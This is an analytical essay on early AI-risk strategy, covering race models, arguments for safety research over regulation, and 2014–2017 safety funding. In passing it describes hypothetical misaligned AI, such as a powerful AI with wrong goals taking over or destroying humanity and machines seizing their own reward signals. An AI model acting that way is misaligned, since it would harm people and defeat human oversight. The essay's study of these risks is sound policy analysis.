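A race is the cause of the danger if most of the danger would disappear without it, and only aggravates the danger if it would remain anyway. Someone can write at length about races and still think they only aggravate the danger.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger comes from competition between teams. In the paper's model, total safety removes all the risk, and a team with no rivals has no reason to choose anything less. A careful builder working alone would therefore be perfectly safe, whereas the goal-specification argument implies that such a builder would still be in danger. Armstrong and colleagues assumed, rather than argued, that precautions work, and left designing them to projects such as Friendly AI.

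We can put the intrinsic difficulty back into the model by supposing that even a team with total safety succeeds only with probability q, because nobody fully knows how to specify the goal. The winner's chance of success is then q × s. The teams' choices stay the same, since a lower q reduces the gain from winning and the cost of cutting corners in the same proportion. For the two bitter rivals with µ = 1, who choose a safety level of ½, the chances of success are:

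| Chance that a fully careful team succeeds (q) | Race, goals unsolved | No race, goals unsolved | Race, goals solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 90% | 50% |

Ending the race removes most of the danger if the problem of goals is fairly easy for a careful team, but if the problem is very hard, ending the race does little good until somebody solves it. People may therefore agree entirely about how developers behave and disagree about whether racing is the main cause only because they disagree about q.

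Shulman and Armstrong seem to have thought that q could be high. They wrote that "given abundant time and centralized careful efforts", people could very probably avoid the risks by giving up dangerous approaches for safer ones. An arms race might not allow that much caution. This is about as close as the early literature came to treating competition as the deciding cause. Soares said that, without a solution, good and bad developers would get equally bad outcomes, which is close to the top row of the table.

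Bostrom (2014) took a position in between, because he expected q to rise with time. He argued in *Superintelligence* that a later arrival date "leaves more time for the development of solutions to the control problem", his name for the problem of controlling a superintelligence. Most of the best ideas dated from the previous decade or so, and he thought progress might continue for a century or more if the problem turned out to be very hard. A race that brings the date forward would therefore make developers less careful and also leave them knowing less about what careful work requires.

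Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build their nests. One of them suggests learning how to tame owls before bringing one home. An elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, and the flock flies off to look for one. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, afraid that the others will return before they have learned how. The flock has no rivals and means no harm, but its impatience limits the time they have. The others could give them more time by waiting, but somebody would still have to learn how to tame an owl.

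In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) also discussed AI risk and failures of global coordination under separate headings, and described a race as "risk-increasing". They wrote that developers in a race might invest less in safety research, refuse to wait for tests, and avoid methods of control that make a machine slower or less capable. Safety research can raise q, while the other two choices are closer to the model's s.

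More recent writers have given the race a larger role. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the race or from the ambiguous period before anyone has built AI with general, human-level abilities. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace disputes that the situation is clearly an arms race, since going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". Her doubt exposes a weakness in the 2013 model, which gives teams no option to wait. If q is 10 percent, winning usually leads to disaster, but the teams race just as hard as before because the model assumes that someone always builds the machine.

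### Where were the companies?

The early work on racing hardly mentions particular companies. Shulman and Armstrong wrote about states in 2011, and *Racing to the Precipice* refers only to "teams". One reader of the 2011 text asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved attention. The reader mentioned IBM's work on Blue Brain, a project to simulate a brain on a computer, and joked that IBM ("big blue") might destroy humanity.

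When early writers mention companies, it is usually as possible builders of AI. The forum essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* imagines the American military confiscating an AI project from Google or Goldman Sachs, without accusing either company of wrongdoing. Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky began with UberTool, a company Hanson invented, which plans to improve its own tools in private until it can "take over the world". Few texts from before 2015 seem to blame a real company for the danger, though a thorough search of the period's blogs might find more.

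There were also few companies to accuse. Google did not buy DeepMind, the London company most openly trying to build general AI, until 2014, and OpenAI was founded at the end of 2015. Some of their founders had talked with the early writers. Bostrom thanks DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg for discussions in the acknowledgments of *Superintelligence*, along with Elon Musk, who later co-founded OpenAI.

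Relations were still friendly in 2017. Open Philanthropy had just formed a partnership with OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit, and Dewey was excited about it. He was also pleased that OpenAI's safety team was doing research with DeepMind's, because in theory the two organizations were competitors.

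## What reasons did the early writers give for research over restriction?

The early writers knew that developers might race and that governments might want a treaty, yet most of them recommended research. One reason, which followed from their explanation of the danger, was that if nobody knows how to state a safe goal, a legislature can't produce that knowledge by requiring it. But a legislature could forbid building the machine until somebody finds out how, so the early writers needed further premises to prefer research. Most of those premises were about politics, timing and enforcement.

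### One team or the whole world

Yudkowsky (2008) made the most detailed case in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group refuses to go along.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries of the world.
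- A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, determination and money for a particular task.

He thought strategies that need everyone's cooperation were impossible. Strategies that need most people's cooperation sometimes work, but he warned that a political movement takes decades, enormous effort and some luck, and that history books mostly record the movements that had an impact. Raising $100 million is also hard, but he considered it "vastly easier" than pushing through a global political change.

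His argument for working on Friendly AI has five premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how to build a Friendly AI, and people who wrongly believe they have built one could cause a global catastrophe.
2. The first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence will probably decide the future, because it could either destroy humanity or protect it from later AIs.
3. Friendly AI is difficult but possible, so a single group could build that first machine.
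4. Paying for such a group is much easier than changing world politics.
5. Halting AI altogether would require everyone to cooperate, and someone will always refuse.

He concluded that a careful group must succeed on its first attempt and finish before a less careful group builds something worse.

Only the claim that nobody knows how to build a Friendly AI comes from the diagnosis, and it could also support restriction. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) observed that few people would press a button they knew would cause a catastrophe. He worried about people who are confident that the button does something else. He wrote that not knowing how to build a Friendly AI isn't deadly in itself "if you know you don't know". A law might help with such overconfidence by requiring builders to explain to outsiders why they expect their machine to be safe. The builders might discover that they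 couldn't, even if the outsiders didn't know how to build a safe one.

The claim about the first machine is a forecast. Yudkowsky's example was the human species, which gained a small lead over chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) finds some of his claims about the speed of a takeover implausible, but points out that the argument requires only an important advantage for whoever comes first. This seems right, since humans took a very long time to pull ahead and the chimpanzees still lost. However, speed matters for the political half of the argument. If the leading AI needed thirty years to become unbeatable, governments would have that long to respond, and a movement that takes decades might succeed in time.

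Yudkowsky also described a slower scenario in which laws could help. If no single AI could do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few unfriendly ones, it would be enough for most developers to do the right thing. Legislation could require researchers to report publicly how they plan to make their AI Friendly, or penalize those whose AIs cause damage. But he added that somebody has to know how to build a Friendly AI, or the other developers will have nothing to copy. This condition does follow from the difficulty of specifying goals.

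He preferred to plan for the faster scenario because he thought technical work to prepare for a sudden jump would still be useful if AI improved gradually, while a plan that relied on gradual improvement would fail catastrophically if there was a jump. This is a good reason for doing the research, but not for doing only that. By his own estimate, a political movement takes decades, so people who wait to see whether AI is improving slowly will start one too late.

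The comparison with $100 million is also less favorable to research than it looks. Yudkowsky compared the difficulty of raising money with the difficulty of achieving a political change, but raising money is only the first step of a research project, while achieving the change is the whole political goal. The fair comparison is between changing world politics and building a Friendly AI before anyone builds a worse machine, which he considered an extremely difficult technical challenge. He may still have been right that research had the better odds, but the ease of fundraising doesn't show it. Years later he came to favor an international halt.

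### Rivals, inspectors and garages

The Singularity Institute gave a shorter answer to Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had called for relinquishing dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, relied on these premises:

1. An AI with the wrong goals could cause human extinction, and AI may improve faster than researchers and policymakers can develop safety measures.
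2. A well-designed AI could offer similarly enormous benefits, such as eradicating diseases and averting nuclear war.
3. Those benefits, together with the competitive advantages of having AI, would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce.
4. Researchers may be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, even though they can't guarantee what it will achieve.

The institute therefore put most of its effort into promoting Friendly AI.

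Research on a hard problem is a better choice than a treaty that is hard to enforce only if there is some reason to think the research can succeed. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it would beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions. They also argued that the tendency to protect a goal, which makes a badly designed AI hard to correct, would help a well-designed one. If it could predict the effects of rewriting itself, it would keep its good goal, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. These are reasons to hope that a solution exists, but they don't show how long it would take to find, which matters a great deal if the alternative is a treaty that might hold for a few decades.

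The lost benefits are a good argument against giving up AI permanently, which Joy seemed to want in the most dangerous cases, but a much weaker one against delaying it. If a ten-year pause postpones a cure for cancer by ten years, many people will die who could have lived, but later generations will still get the cure. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction could reasonably accept that loss.

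The research that Yudkowsky and colleagues thought worth funding included political questions, such as how countries could cooperate on AI and how to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety might win. They had no treaty to recommend at the time and saw cooperation as another subject for research.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, worked out the enforcement problem in more detail. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, wanted the American government to support friendly AI and not to prohibit or heavily regulate AI research. His premises were:

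1. AI brings military advantages, so rival states will not give it up, and if the United States did so alone, rogue nations would have more reason to develop it.
2. Nobody could verify a worldwide ban, because there are many routes to strong AI, meaning machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought, and some need very few resources.
3. Even a single country would struggle to enforce a ban on its own residents, since the research is cheap and the resulting inventions are profitable.
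4. An AI would not necessarily be malevolent, and programmers could deal with an indifferent one by making it weigh human values.
5. The government doesn't know enough to write clear requirements for a friendly AI, or even to define what a finished one would look like.

He therefore proposed grants like those of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. The program would start small and grow if it worked. He also considered a prize for the first friendly AI, but a prize needs a clear test for when it has been won. He noted that the Singularity Institute also thought relinquishment infeasible but seemed to want the government to stay out. He wanted public money to give friendly AI a head start.

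Like the institute, McGinnis favored research, but he thought fears of AI were overblown and expected indifference to be "much more easily cured" than malevolence. Yudkowsky thought that an AI indifferent to people was the main danger, and that curing its indifference would be extremely difficult technically. Despite this disagreement, they could both recommend research because they agreed that a ban would fail.

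Yudkowsky's strongest argument for responding to the difficulty of specifying goals with research rather than restriction is that government regulators can't set a standard for friendliness if nobody can say what friendliness is. But rules don't have to describe a safe product. Drug regulators don't know how to design a safe heart medicine, but they can still keep one off the market until its maker produces evidence from trials. Yudkowsky's own examples of useful laws, public reports and penalties for damage, also leave the technical knowledge to the developers. The difficulty returns if nobody knows what evidence should count, because regulators would then have to approve everything or nothing.

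McGinnis wrote that "artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage," while a nuclear bomb takes substantial infrastructure. Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insights. If that were true, inspectors would have nothing to look for. But developers now train the most capable systems in data centers with many thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies and governments can afford. Inspectors could find such a data center far more easily than a garage project. Restrictions could still be hard to enforce, because people can copy a finished program and computers keep improving. McGinnis expected computers to become a million times more powerful in thirty years, and at that rate a project that fills a data center today might eventually fit in a garage.

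He also argued from nuclear weapons, pointing to Iran and North Korea as evidence that nobody can persuade rogue nations to disarm. Those cases show only that a treaty can fail to stop every country. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could have built them, and treaties are part of the reason. An AI treaty that most countries obey could likewise remove most of the danger, unless Yudkowsky's forecast is right and the first powerful machine decides everything, in which case a single violation would be enough to defeat the treaty.

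McGinnis's objections to Joy's proposed oath for scientists are harder to answer. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they don't share Joy's forecasts, and governments would not let their own researchers keep it. Even a sincere scientist might not know how to comply, since nobody can predict which discoveries will lead to dangerous AI in the long run.

### Changing the order

Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of trying to stop the dangerous ones permanently. He introduced this strategy, called differential technological development, in 2002 and returned to it in *Superintelligence*. It rests on a conjecture that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If so, there is little point in asking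 whether superintelligence should exist, but people can still influence when it arrives, who builds it and what else they have invented by then.

Suppose that researchers need 30 years to solve the problem of goals and that superintelligence is 20 years away. They would finish in time if they worked one and a half times as fast or if AI progressed at two thirds of its expected speed. Both produce the same order of events, so Bostrom's principle gives no reason to prefer research over restriction until someone estimates the expense and other downsides of each.

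The original wording of the principle includes restriction. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* words it as an instruction to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" as well as to accelerate beneficial ones, and lists slowing the development of superintelligence among its policies. A passage from Bostrom's book, quoted in the forum post *Differential technological development*, mentions influencing a technology by "turning funding spigots on or off (and by wielding other policy instruments)". Those other instruments could include a tax, a license or a moratorium.

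In practice, people who followed the principle mostly tried to speed up safety work. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter offers a plausible reason. He wrote that a small group can speed up a desirable technology, but slowing a dangerous one requires most people to cooperate, which is difficult, and halting it tends to require everyone to cooperate, which is impossible. A donor can fund a research group next month, but would have to persuade many people to slow anything down. This is a political judgment, and it would apply equally to a dangerous virus or weapon that everybody understood.

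Bostrom's last chapter turns to what people should do first. The reading group's notes on it, *Superintelligence 29*, summarize an argument with these premises:

1. A discovery is valuable because people have the answer earlier than they otherwise would. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy the date hardly matters, but for AI safety it matters a lot.
2. The future of AI is so uncertain that people should choose projects that would be good in many scenarios and on many moral views.
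3. They should also choose projects in which extra effort makes a large difference.

Bostrom thought that strategic analysis and capacity building met these conditions. Strategic analysis includes looking for "crucial considerations", ideas that could show that a seemingly helpful action is harmful, or the reverse. Capacity building means gathering capable people, including a network of well-informed donors, who take the future seriously and can respond to what they learn. He also suggested technical safety research and promoting good practices among AI researchers.

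This is an argument for keeping options open, and it works fairly well against a law that would be hard to repeal. If research next year might show that slowing AI does more harm than good, it makes sense to do that research before asking for the law. However, one member of the reading group doubted the general rule of preferring projects that are good in every scenario. A project that is good on average can be better, and the member thought the rule made sense only if people tend to overrate their own interventions. Research isn't harmless in every scenario either, because a method that makes an AI system more obedient also makes it easier to sell, which can bring more money into the race.

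The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 recommended research but offered little argument against other approaches. Open Philanthropy quoted its call for "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". Many prominent machine learning researchers signed the letter, whose wording could be accepted both by people who feared extinction and by people who only wanted more reliable software. Open Philanthropy was unsure how many signatories thought losing control of an advanced machine was a problem worth researching.

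The letter did not ask for regulation, but the institute included it among the topics for research in the call for grant proposals that followed. The institute asked which AI policies were worth studying, from voluntary industry guidelines to mandatory regulation. It suggested judging them by, for example, whether anyone could verify compliance, whether they could be enforced and whether they would stifle desirable technology. Applicants could also study whether to ban some autonomous weapons.

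### Too early for a law

Some people thought it was too early even for research. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in an interview quoted in the reading group's notes that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Perhaps it would be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now. A member of the group replied that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to notice, but people might not notice when AI safety became a problem they could work on, and by then it might be too late.

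Open Philanthropy took this worry seriously in its 2015 report. It thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so other people might do the most important work later and make early efforts redundant. But a mature research field might take many years to build, and experts in a survey had given some chance of very capable machines within a decade. It therefore favored starting research early. On regulation it reached the opposite conclusion, by this argument:

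1. People understand neither the potential risks nor the policy options well.
2. Regulation adopted without that understanding could be counterproductive.
3. Careful study of policy would make unnecessary regulation less likely, and would improve any regulation that came anyway.
4. Technical research is particularly unlikely to cause regulation, because people would see less need for it if computer scientists seemed to be paying attention to the risks.

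The point about poorly understood risks follows partly from the difficulty of specifying goals, since it is hard to legislate about an unsolved technical problem. The other reasons are guesses about how governments behave, and Open Philanthropy presented them as such. The last is the most questionable, because research could reduce the perceived need for regulation without reducing the danger, for example if a company set up a small safety team and that satisfied its critics. Open Philanthropy treated the lower perceived need as reassuring, which makes sense only if the need was exaggerated or the researchers were likely to succeed. It also conceded that research might draw attention to safety problems and so make regulation more likely.

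Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, announced in 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority for the organization. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the three tests that it used to choose among causes:

1. Importance: there was at least a 10 percent chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and a serious accident or misuse could be a global catastrophe.
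2. Neglectedness: most AI research was not about reducing such risks, and few donors paid for the research that was.
3. Tractability: researchers could already do useful work, such as designing machines that learn people's values or that don't seize control of their own reward signals.

His biggest reservation had long been whether the problem was tractable. He had thought that by the time powerful AI arrived, it would be too different from current systems for early technical work to matter. He changed his mind partly because he now thought powerful AI might come within 20 years, and partly because experts had described concrete problems to him. In the preceding months Open Philanthropy had asked 35 researchers for their views and spoken to 25 of them. They included fewer strong skeptics than he expected, although several people who were probably skeptical declined to talk.

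Regulation doesn't obviously fail the same tests. A good law on AI would have been as important as good research, and it was also neglected, since very few people were working on one. But Karnofsky expected laws to do harm. He thought regulating the AI of 2016 would hold back systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, and might drive research underground or abroad. Raising the alarm could also make AI researchers who opposed regulation hostile to any discussion of the risks, and he considered them the best people to work on the problem.

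He did not rule out regulation later. He wanted to fund institutions that could advise the public on whether and when governments should intervene, even if they advised against it for the foreseeable future. He also worried that people paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, which could lead to the premature regulation he feared.

Karnofsky's arguments depend more on when they were made than the other arguments for research do. "Premature" implies that a right time may come, and the claim that AI posed few risks was explicitly about the systems of 2016. A reader who was completely convinced then would have to reconsider whenever the systems or the political situation changed much.

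### What the diagnosis contributes

We can now separate the premises that depend on the difficulty of specifying goals from those that don't.

| Premise | Who used it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to give a powerful machine safe goals. | Yudkowsky | The diagnosis |
| Governments can't write clear requirements for a safe AI. | McGinnis | Mostly the diagnosis, plus the assumption that rules must describe a safe machine |
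| Researchers can find the missing knowledge. | Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky and colleagues, Karnofsky | A judgment about the technical problem, which the diagnosis makes less certain |
| The first powerful machine will decide the outcome. | Yudkowsky | A forecast about how AI will develop |
| Money for research is easier to get than political change. | Yudkowsky | A judgment about politics |
| Nobody could enforce a worldwide ban. | Yudkowsky and colleagues, McGinnis | A judgment about enforcement |
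| Regulation now would be too early. | Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky | A judgment about timing |
| Restrictions would sacrifice large benefits. | Yudkowsky and colleagues, Karnofsky | A judgment about the value of AI |

The diagnosis shows that research is necessary for anyone who eventually wants to build a powerful machine safely. It doesn't show that research is enough or should come without restrictions. It slightly weakens the case for relying on research alone, because the harder the problem is, the less likely researchers are to finish in time.

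The other premises don't depend on the diagnosis. Someone who rejects it and fears only that dictators will misuse AI could still oppose a ban because, like McGinnis, they expect it to favor the worst governments.

### Can a law buy time?

A law can't produce the knowledge needed to specify an AI's goals, but it can give people more time to look for it. Someone could therefore accept that the danger comes from the difficulty of specifying goals and still favor restriction. The early writers could have made this argument, since Bostrom had argued that there would be more time for research if AI arrived later. Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, wanted to ease the race so that developers would take fewer risks and have more time to plan, and recommended MIRI's work as one important way to help.

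Extra time helps most when there are researchers to use it. Suppose the problem of specifying goals needs 2,000 years of one researcher's work, and powerful AI is 20 years away. A field of 20 researchers would complete 400 of those years in time. A law that delayed AI by a decade would raise this to 600, and hiring 60 more researchers without the law would raise it to 1,600. Only both together would be enough, because 80 researchers could complete 2,400 years of work in three decades. Real researchers aren't interchangeable, but the example shows why it can be a mistake to treat research and restriction as rivals. It also supports paying for research first, because in 2008 there was almost nobody to use the time a delay would have added.

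The timing of the delay also matters. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI came closer. If so, a year of research on nearly dangerous machines is worth more than a year of research before they exist, and a law that added a few years at that late stage would be especially valuable.

A law also doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Yudkowsky compared building one AI after another to dealing from a deck of cards, in which the ace of clubs must eventually turn up. Suppose a ban has a 2 percent chance of failing each year. It will more likely than not have failed after 35 years, and in that sense he was right that it can't last. But it would hold for 50 years on average, which is longer than the field has existed. An occasional violation is therefore much less of a problem if the ban only has to last until researchers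 have an answer, rather than forever.

There are serious objections to buying time. A law may stop only the developers who obey it, who are probably also the more careful ones, and so give reckless developers the lead. Delay could also make the eventual change more sudden. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that if hardware kept improving before the software for powerful AI existed, developers might eventually be able to run many copies of the first such AI at high speed. A ban on AI programs that left chipmakers alone would increase the hardware available for this. Governments could limit chips as well, but they would then be regulating a much larger industry.

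Whether a delay is worth these drawbacks depends on how hard the problem is and how soon the machines will arrive. A ten-year delay would be mostly wasted if a solution were two years away, but if a solution were thirty years away and the machines only five, research without a delay would almost certainly come too late. A later forum post, *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, bases the choice among strategies on the same two factors, with the expectation that policymakers will adapt as they learn more about both.

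In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. The proposal is compatible with Yudkowsky's 2008 view that halting a technology is impossible and slowing it is merely difficult, but he saw that difficulty as a reason to work on something else.

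## Was it the diagnosis or the circumstances that sent money to research?

The early writers argued for research, but that doesn't show that their arguments persuaded donors to fund it. A donor may believe that nobody knows how to state a safe goal and still fund research mainly because his friends do, or because he dislikes regulators. To find out why donors funded research, we can look at what they paid for, and at people who accepted the diagnosis but wanted laws anyway.

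### What the donors paid for

The field had little money in 2014. Open Philanthropy put MIRI's revenue that year at $1,237,557 and the Future of Humanity Institute's annual budget at about $1 million, some of which went to dangers other than AI. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that these two organizations did almost all the work on AI safety in 2014 and spent $1.75 million on it. About half paid for research on strategic questions at Oxford and half for MIRI's technical research. Total spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. These figures are rough and leave out computer scientists who worked on reliable software for other reasons.

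The growth began in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published its open letter. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. More than 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total, and in July the institute chose 37 projects. Musk had limited this round to $6 million, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to pay for strong proposals that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

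The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every grant. The listed amounts add up to about $6.7 million, slightly less than the $7.1 million the institute announced. Going by the titles and summaries of the projects, the money went to:

| Kind of work | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 24 | $3.8 million | 57% |
| Policy, law, economics and strategy | 11 | $2.7 million | 40% |
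| Training in reasoning skills | 2 | $0.2 million | 3% |

A few projects, such as one on the threats that AI poses to the financial system, could count as either technical or policy work.

The largest of the 37 grants, $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom, made up more than half of the policy money. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, quotes Bostrom's plan for a center that would develop policies for governments and industry leaders to adopt. Other grantees also studied regulation, according to the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Peter Asaro asked who should be liable when an autonomous machine causes harm. Seth Baum planned to model how people might build superintelligence and how much government safety requirements would help.

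The donors paid people to think about laws, but none of the 37 grants seems to have paid anyone to campaign for one. The institute spent only 3 percent of its 2015 budget on outreach, mainly on a news website. The donors preferred research of any kind to campaigning more strongly than they preferred computer science to policy.

The difficulty of specifying goals does not seem to have directed all this money, because only nine of the 24 technical grants were about goals. Those nine received about $1.7 million, so about a quarter of the money went directly to the problem that the early writers considered central. They included $342,727 for Stuart Russell's work on "value alignment" and $250,000 for MIRI. The other fifteen covered such things as proving that software does what its designers intended, predicting when a neural network will be wrong, and getting AI systems to explain their decisions.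 Anyone who wants reliable machines would want this research, whether or not they worry about specifying goals.

Open Philanthropy soon became a bigger funder than Musk. *Timeline of AI safety* lists its grants, of which these are the main ones up to the end of 2017:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million | The mixed program described above |
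| August 2016 | Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million | Technical |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million | Technical |
| March 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | $2.0 million | Mostly strategy |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | Partnership with an AI developer |
| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1.5 million | Governance |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million | Technical |
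| July 2017 | Yale University | $0.3 million | International politics of AI |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million | Technical |

Excluding OpenAI and the mixed program, technical work received about three times as much money as policy and strategy. AI Impacts noticed early in 2017 that funding for non-technical work was falling behind, and suggested a practical reason much like Daniel Dewey's, that there was no clear way to train people for it.

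### Thirty million dollars for a seat on the board

The grant to OpenAI was larger than all the others in the table combined. It is also the hardest to explain by the difficulty of specifying goals, because most of OpenAI's work went into making AI more capable. AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI probably had 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016.

Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for its grant to OpenAI depended on the partnership rather than the work the money would fund. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy also hoped to get to know top researchers and make safety research more respectable. It thought that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risks.

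It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A critic, Hoffman (2017), argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement, since the money alone meant little to it.

The grant shows that Open Philanthropy cared about how developers behave, because it paid for a board seat, which is a way to influence that behavior. A funder who thought that only the technical problem mattered, and that careful and careless builders would fail equally, would have had little reason to pay for one. Open Philanthropy tried to improve conduct from inside a friendly organization while it still considered advocacy for regulation premature.

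### People who shared the diagnosis and wanted laws

In 2013 MIRI itself published a report that supported regulation, a survey of proposed responses to AI risk by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy. They accepted the standard diagnosis. In the version that a physics journal published at the end of 2014, they listed regulation among the most promising proposals for the medium term, and for the long term they favored machines that learn human values. Sotala later received one of the Future of Life Institute's smaller grants.

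The survey describes several proposals for regulation. Yampolskiy had proposed boards like those that review medical experiments, with the power to supervise, defund or ban dangerous AI research. Grant Wilson wanted a treaty under which governments would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit any line of research that experts decided gave reasonable cause for concern.

Sotala and Yampolskiy had the usual worries about enforcing regulation. They also expected that industries would lobby and that developers who thought the fears were silly might obey only the letter of the rules. But they noted that many technologies are already regulated internationally, and they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. They still agreed with those who considered safety research the primary solution. So their survey shows that someone can accept the diagnosis and support regulation, but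 not that the diagnosis leads people to put regulation first.

Musk went further in public on October 24, 2014, when he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He was increasingly inclined to think there should be "some regulatory oversight", perhaps both national and international, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a page from a Cambridge research center, reports that he also compared developing AI to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon he is summoning. The comparison warns about overconfident builders more than wicked ones. Musk had also endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), so he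 knew the argument about goals.

Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a machine could wipe people out through indifference, without being evil. In a second post soon afterwards, he called on governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI.

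Neither man seems to have spent much on getting such laws passed at the time. Less than three months after asking for oversight, Musk paid for research instead. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes his reason, that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and he agreed with them. In December 2015 he and Altman announced OpenAI. They may have thought that regulation was the government's job. Paying for research was also much easier, since hundreds of applicants were asking for grants and hardly anyone was campaigning for an AI law.

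These cases rule out the simplest version of the theory, that people who trace the danger to badly stated goals must prefer research to laws. They are compatible with a weaker version, that the diagnosis makes research the natural place to start. The views of Richard Posner, a federal judge known for applying free-market economics to the law, are slight evidence for this weaker version. *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a MIRI post about his 2004 book on catastrophes, in which he worried that machines might become self-aware and refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species". Posner thus feared a hostile machine more than a badly stated goal, and he proposed a federal board that could forbid dangerous research. But he intended the board for every dangerous science, and he thought special efforts on AI could wait.

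### Companies, donors, politics and friends

People have offered at least four other reasons why the money went to research. All four were true to some extent, so evidence that fits one of them doesn't show that it was the main cause. To test that, we have to ask what would have happened if it had been.

| Suppose the main cause was | Then we would expect |
|---|---|
| The difficulty of specifying goals | The same people to favor laws against dangers that they trace to human conduct |
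| A lack of companies to regulate | Donors to turn from research to laws soon after AI companies appear |
| Donors from the technology industry | Donors from other backgrounds to make different choices |
| Libertarian authors | Authors who trust governments to want laws, and libertarians to resist even laws that would work |
| The need for AI researchers as allies | Donors to avoid restrictions that AI researchers dislike, support those they like, and befriend AI companies |

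The lack of AI companies explains quite well why money went to research in the 2000s. When the Singularity Institute started in 2000, the labs that later led the field did not exist. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and Google's research group Google Brain in 2011. A campaign in 2005 would have had to ask legislators to control something nobody was close to building.

But most of the growth in research funding came after Google bought DeepMind in 2014. When OpenAI appeared as a second major developer, Open Philanthropy paid to join its board. The Future of Life Institute did not call for a pause in AI development until 2023. The lack of visible danger explains this better than a lack of companies to target. A company with harmless products isn't much of a target, and alarming products arrived only with ChatGPT in late 2022. Until then, a law would have been hard to pass however many companies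 there were.

*Timeline of AI safety* lists Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the main early funders. Later money came largely from Musk and from the Facebook fortune behind Open Philanthropy. People who had made money by building software might think of a dangerous technology as an engineering problem. When the 2015 grants came out, Tallinn compared advanced AI to a rocket, which first needs acceleration and then also needs steering, but he didn't mention a need to slow down.

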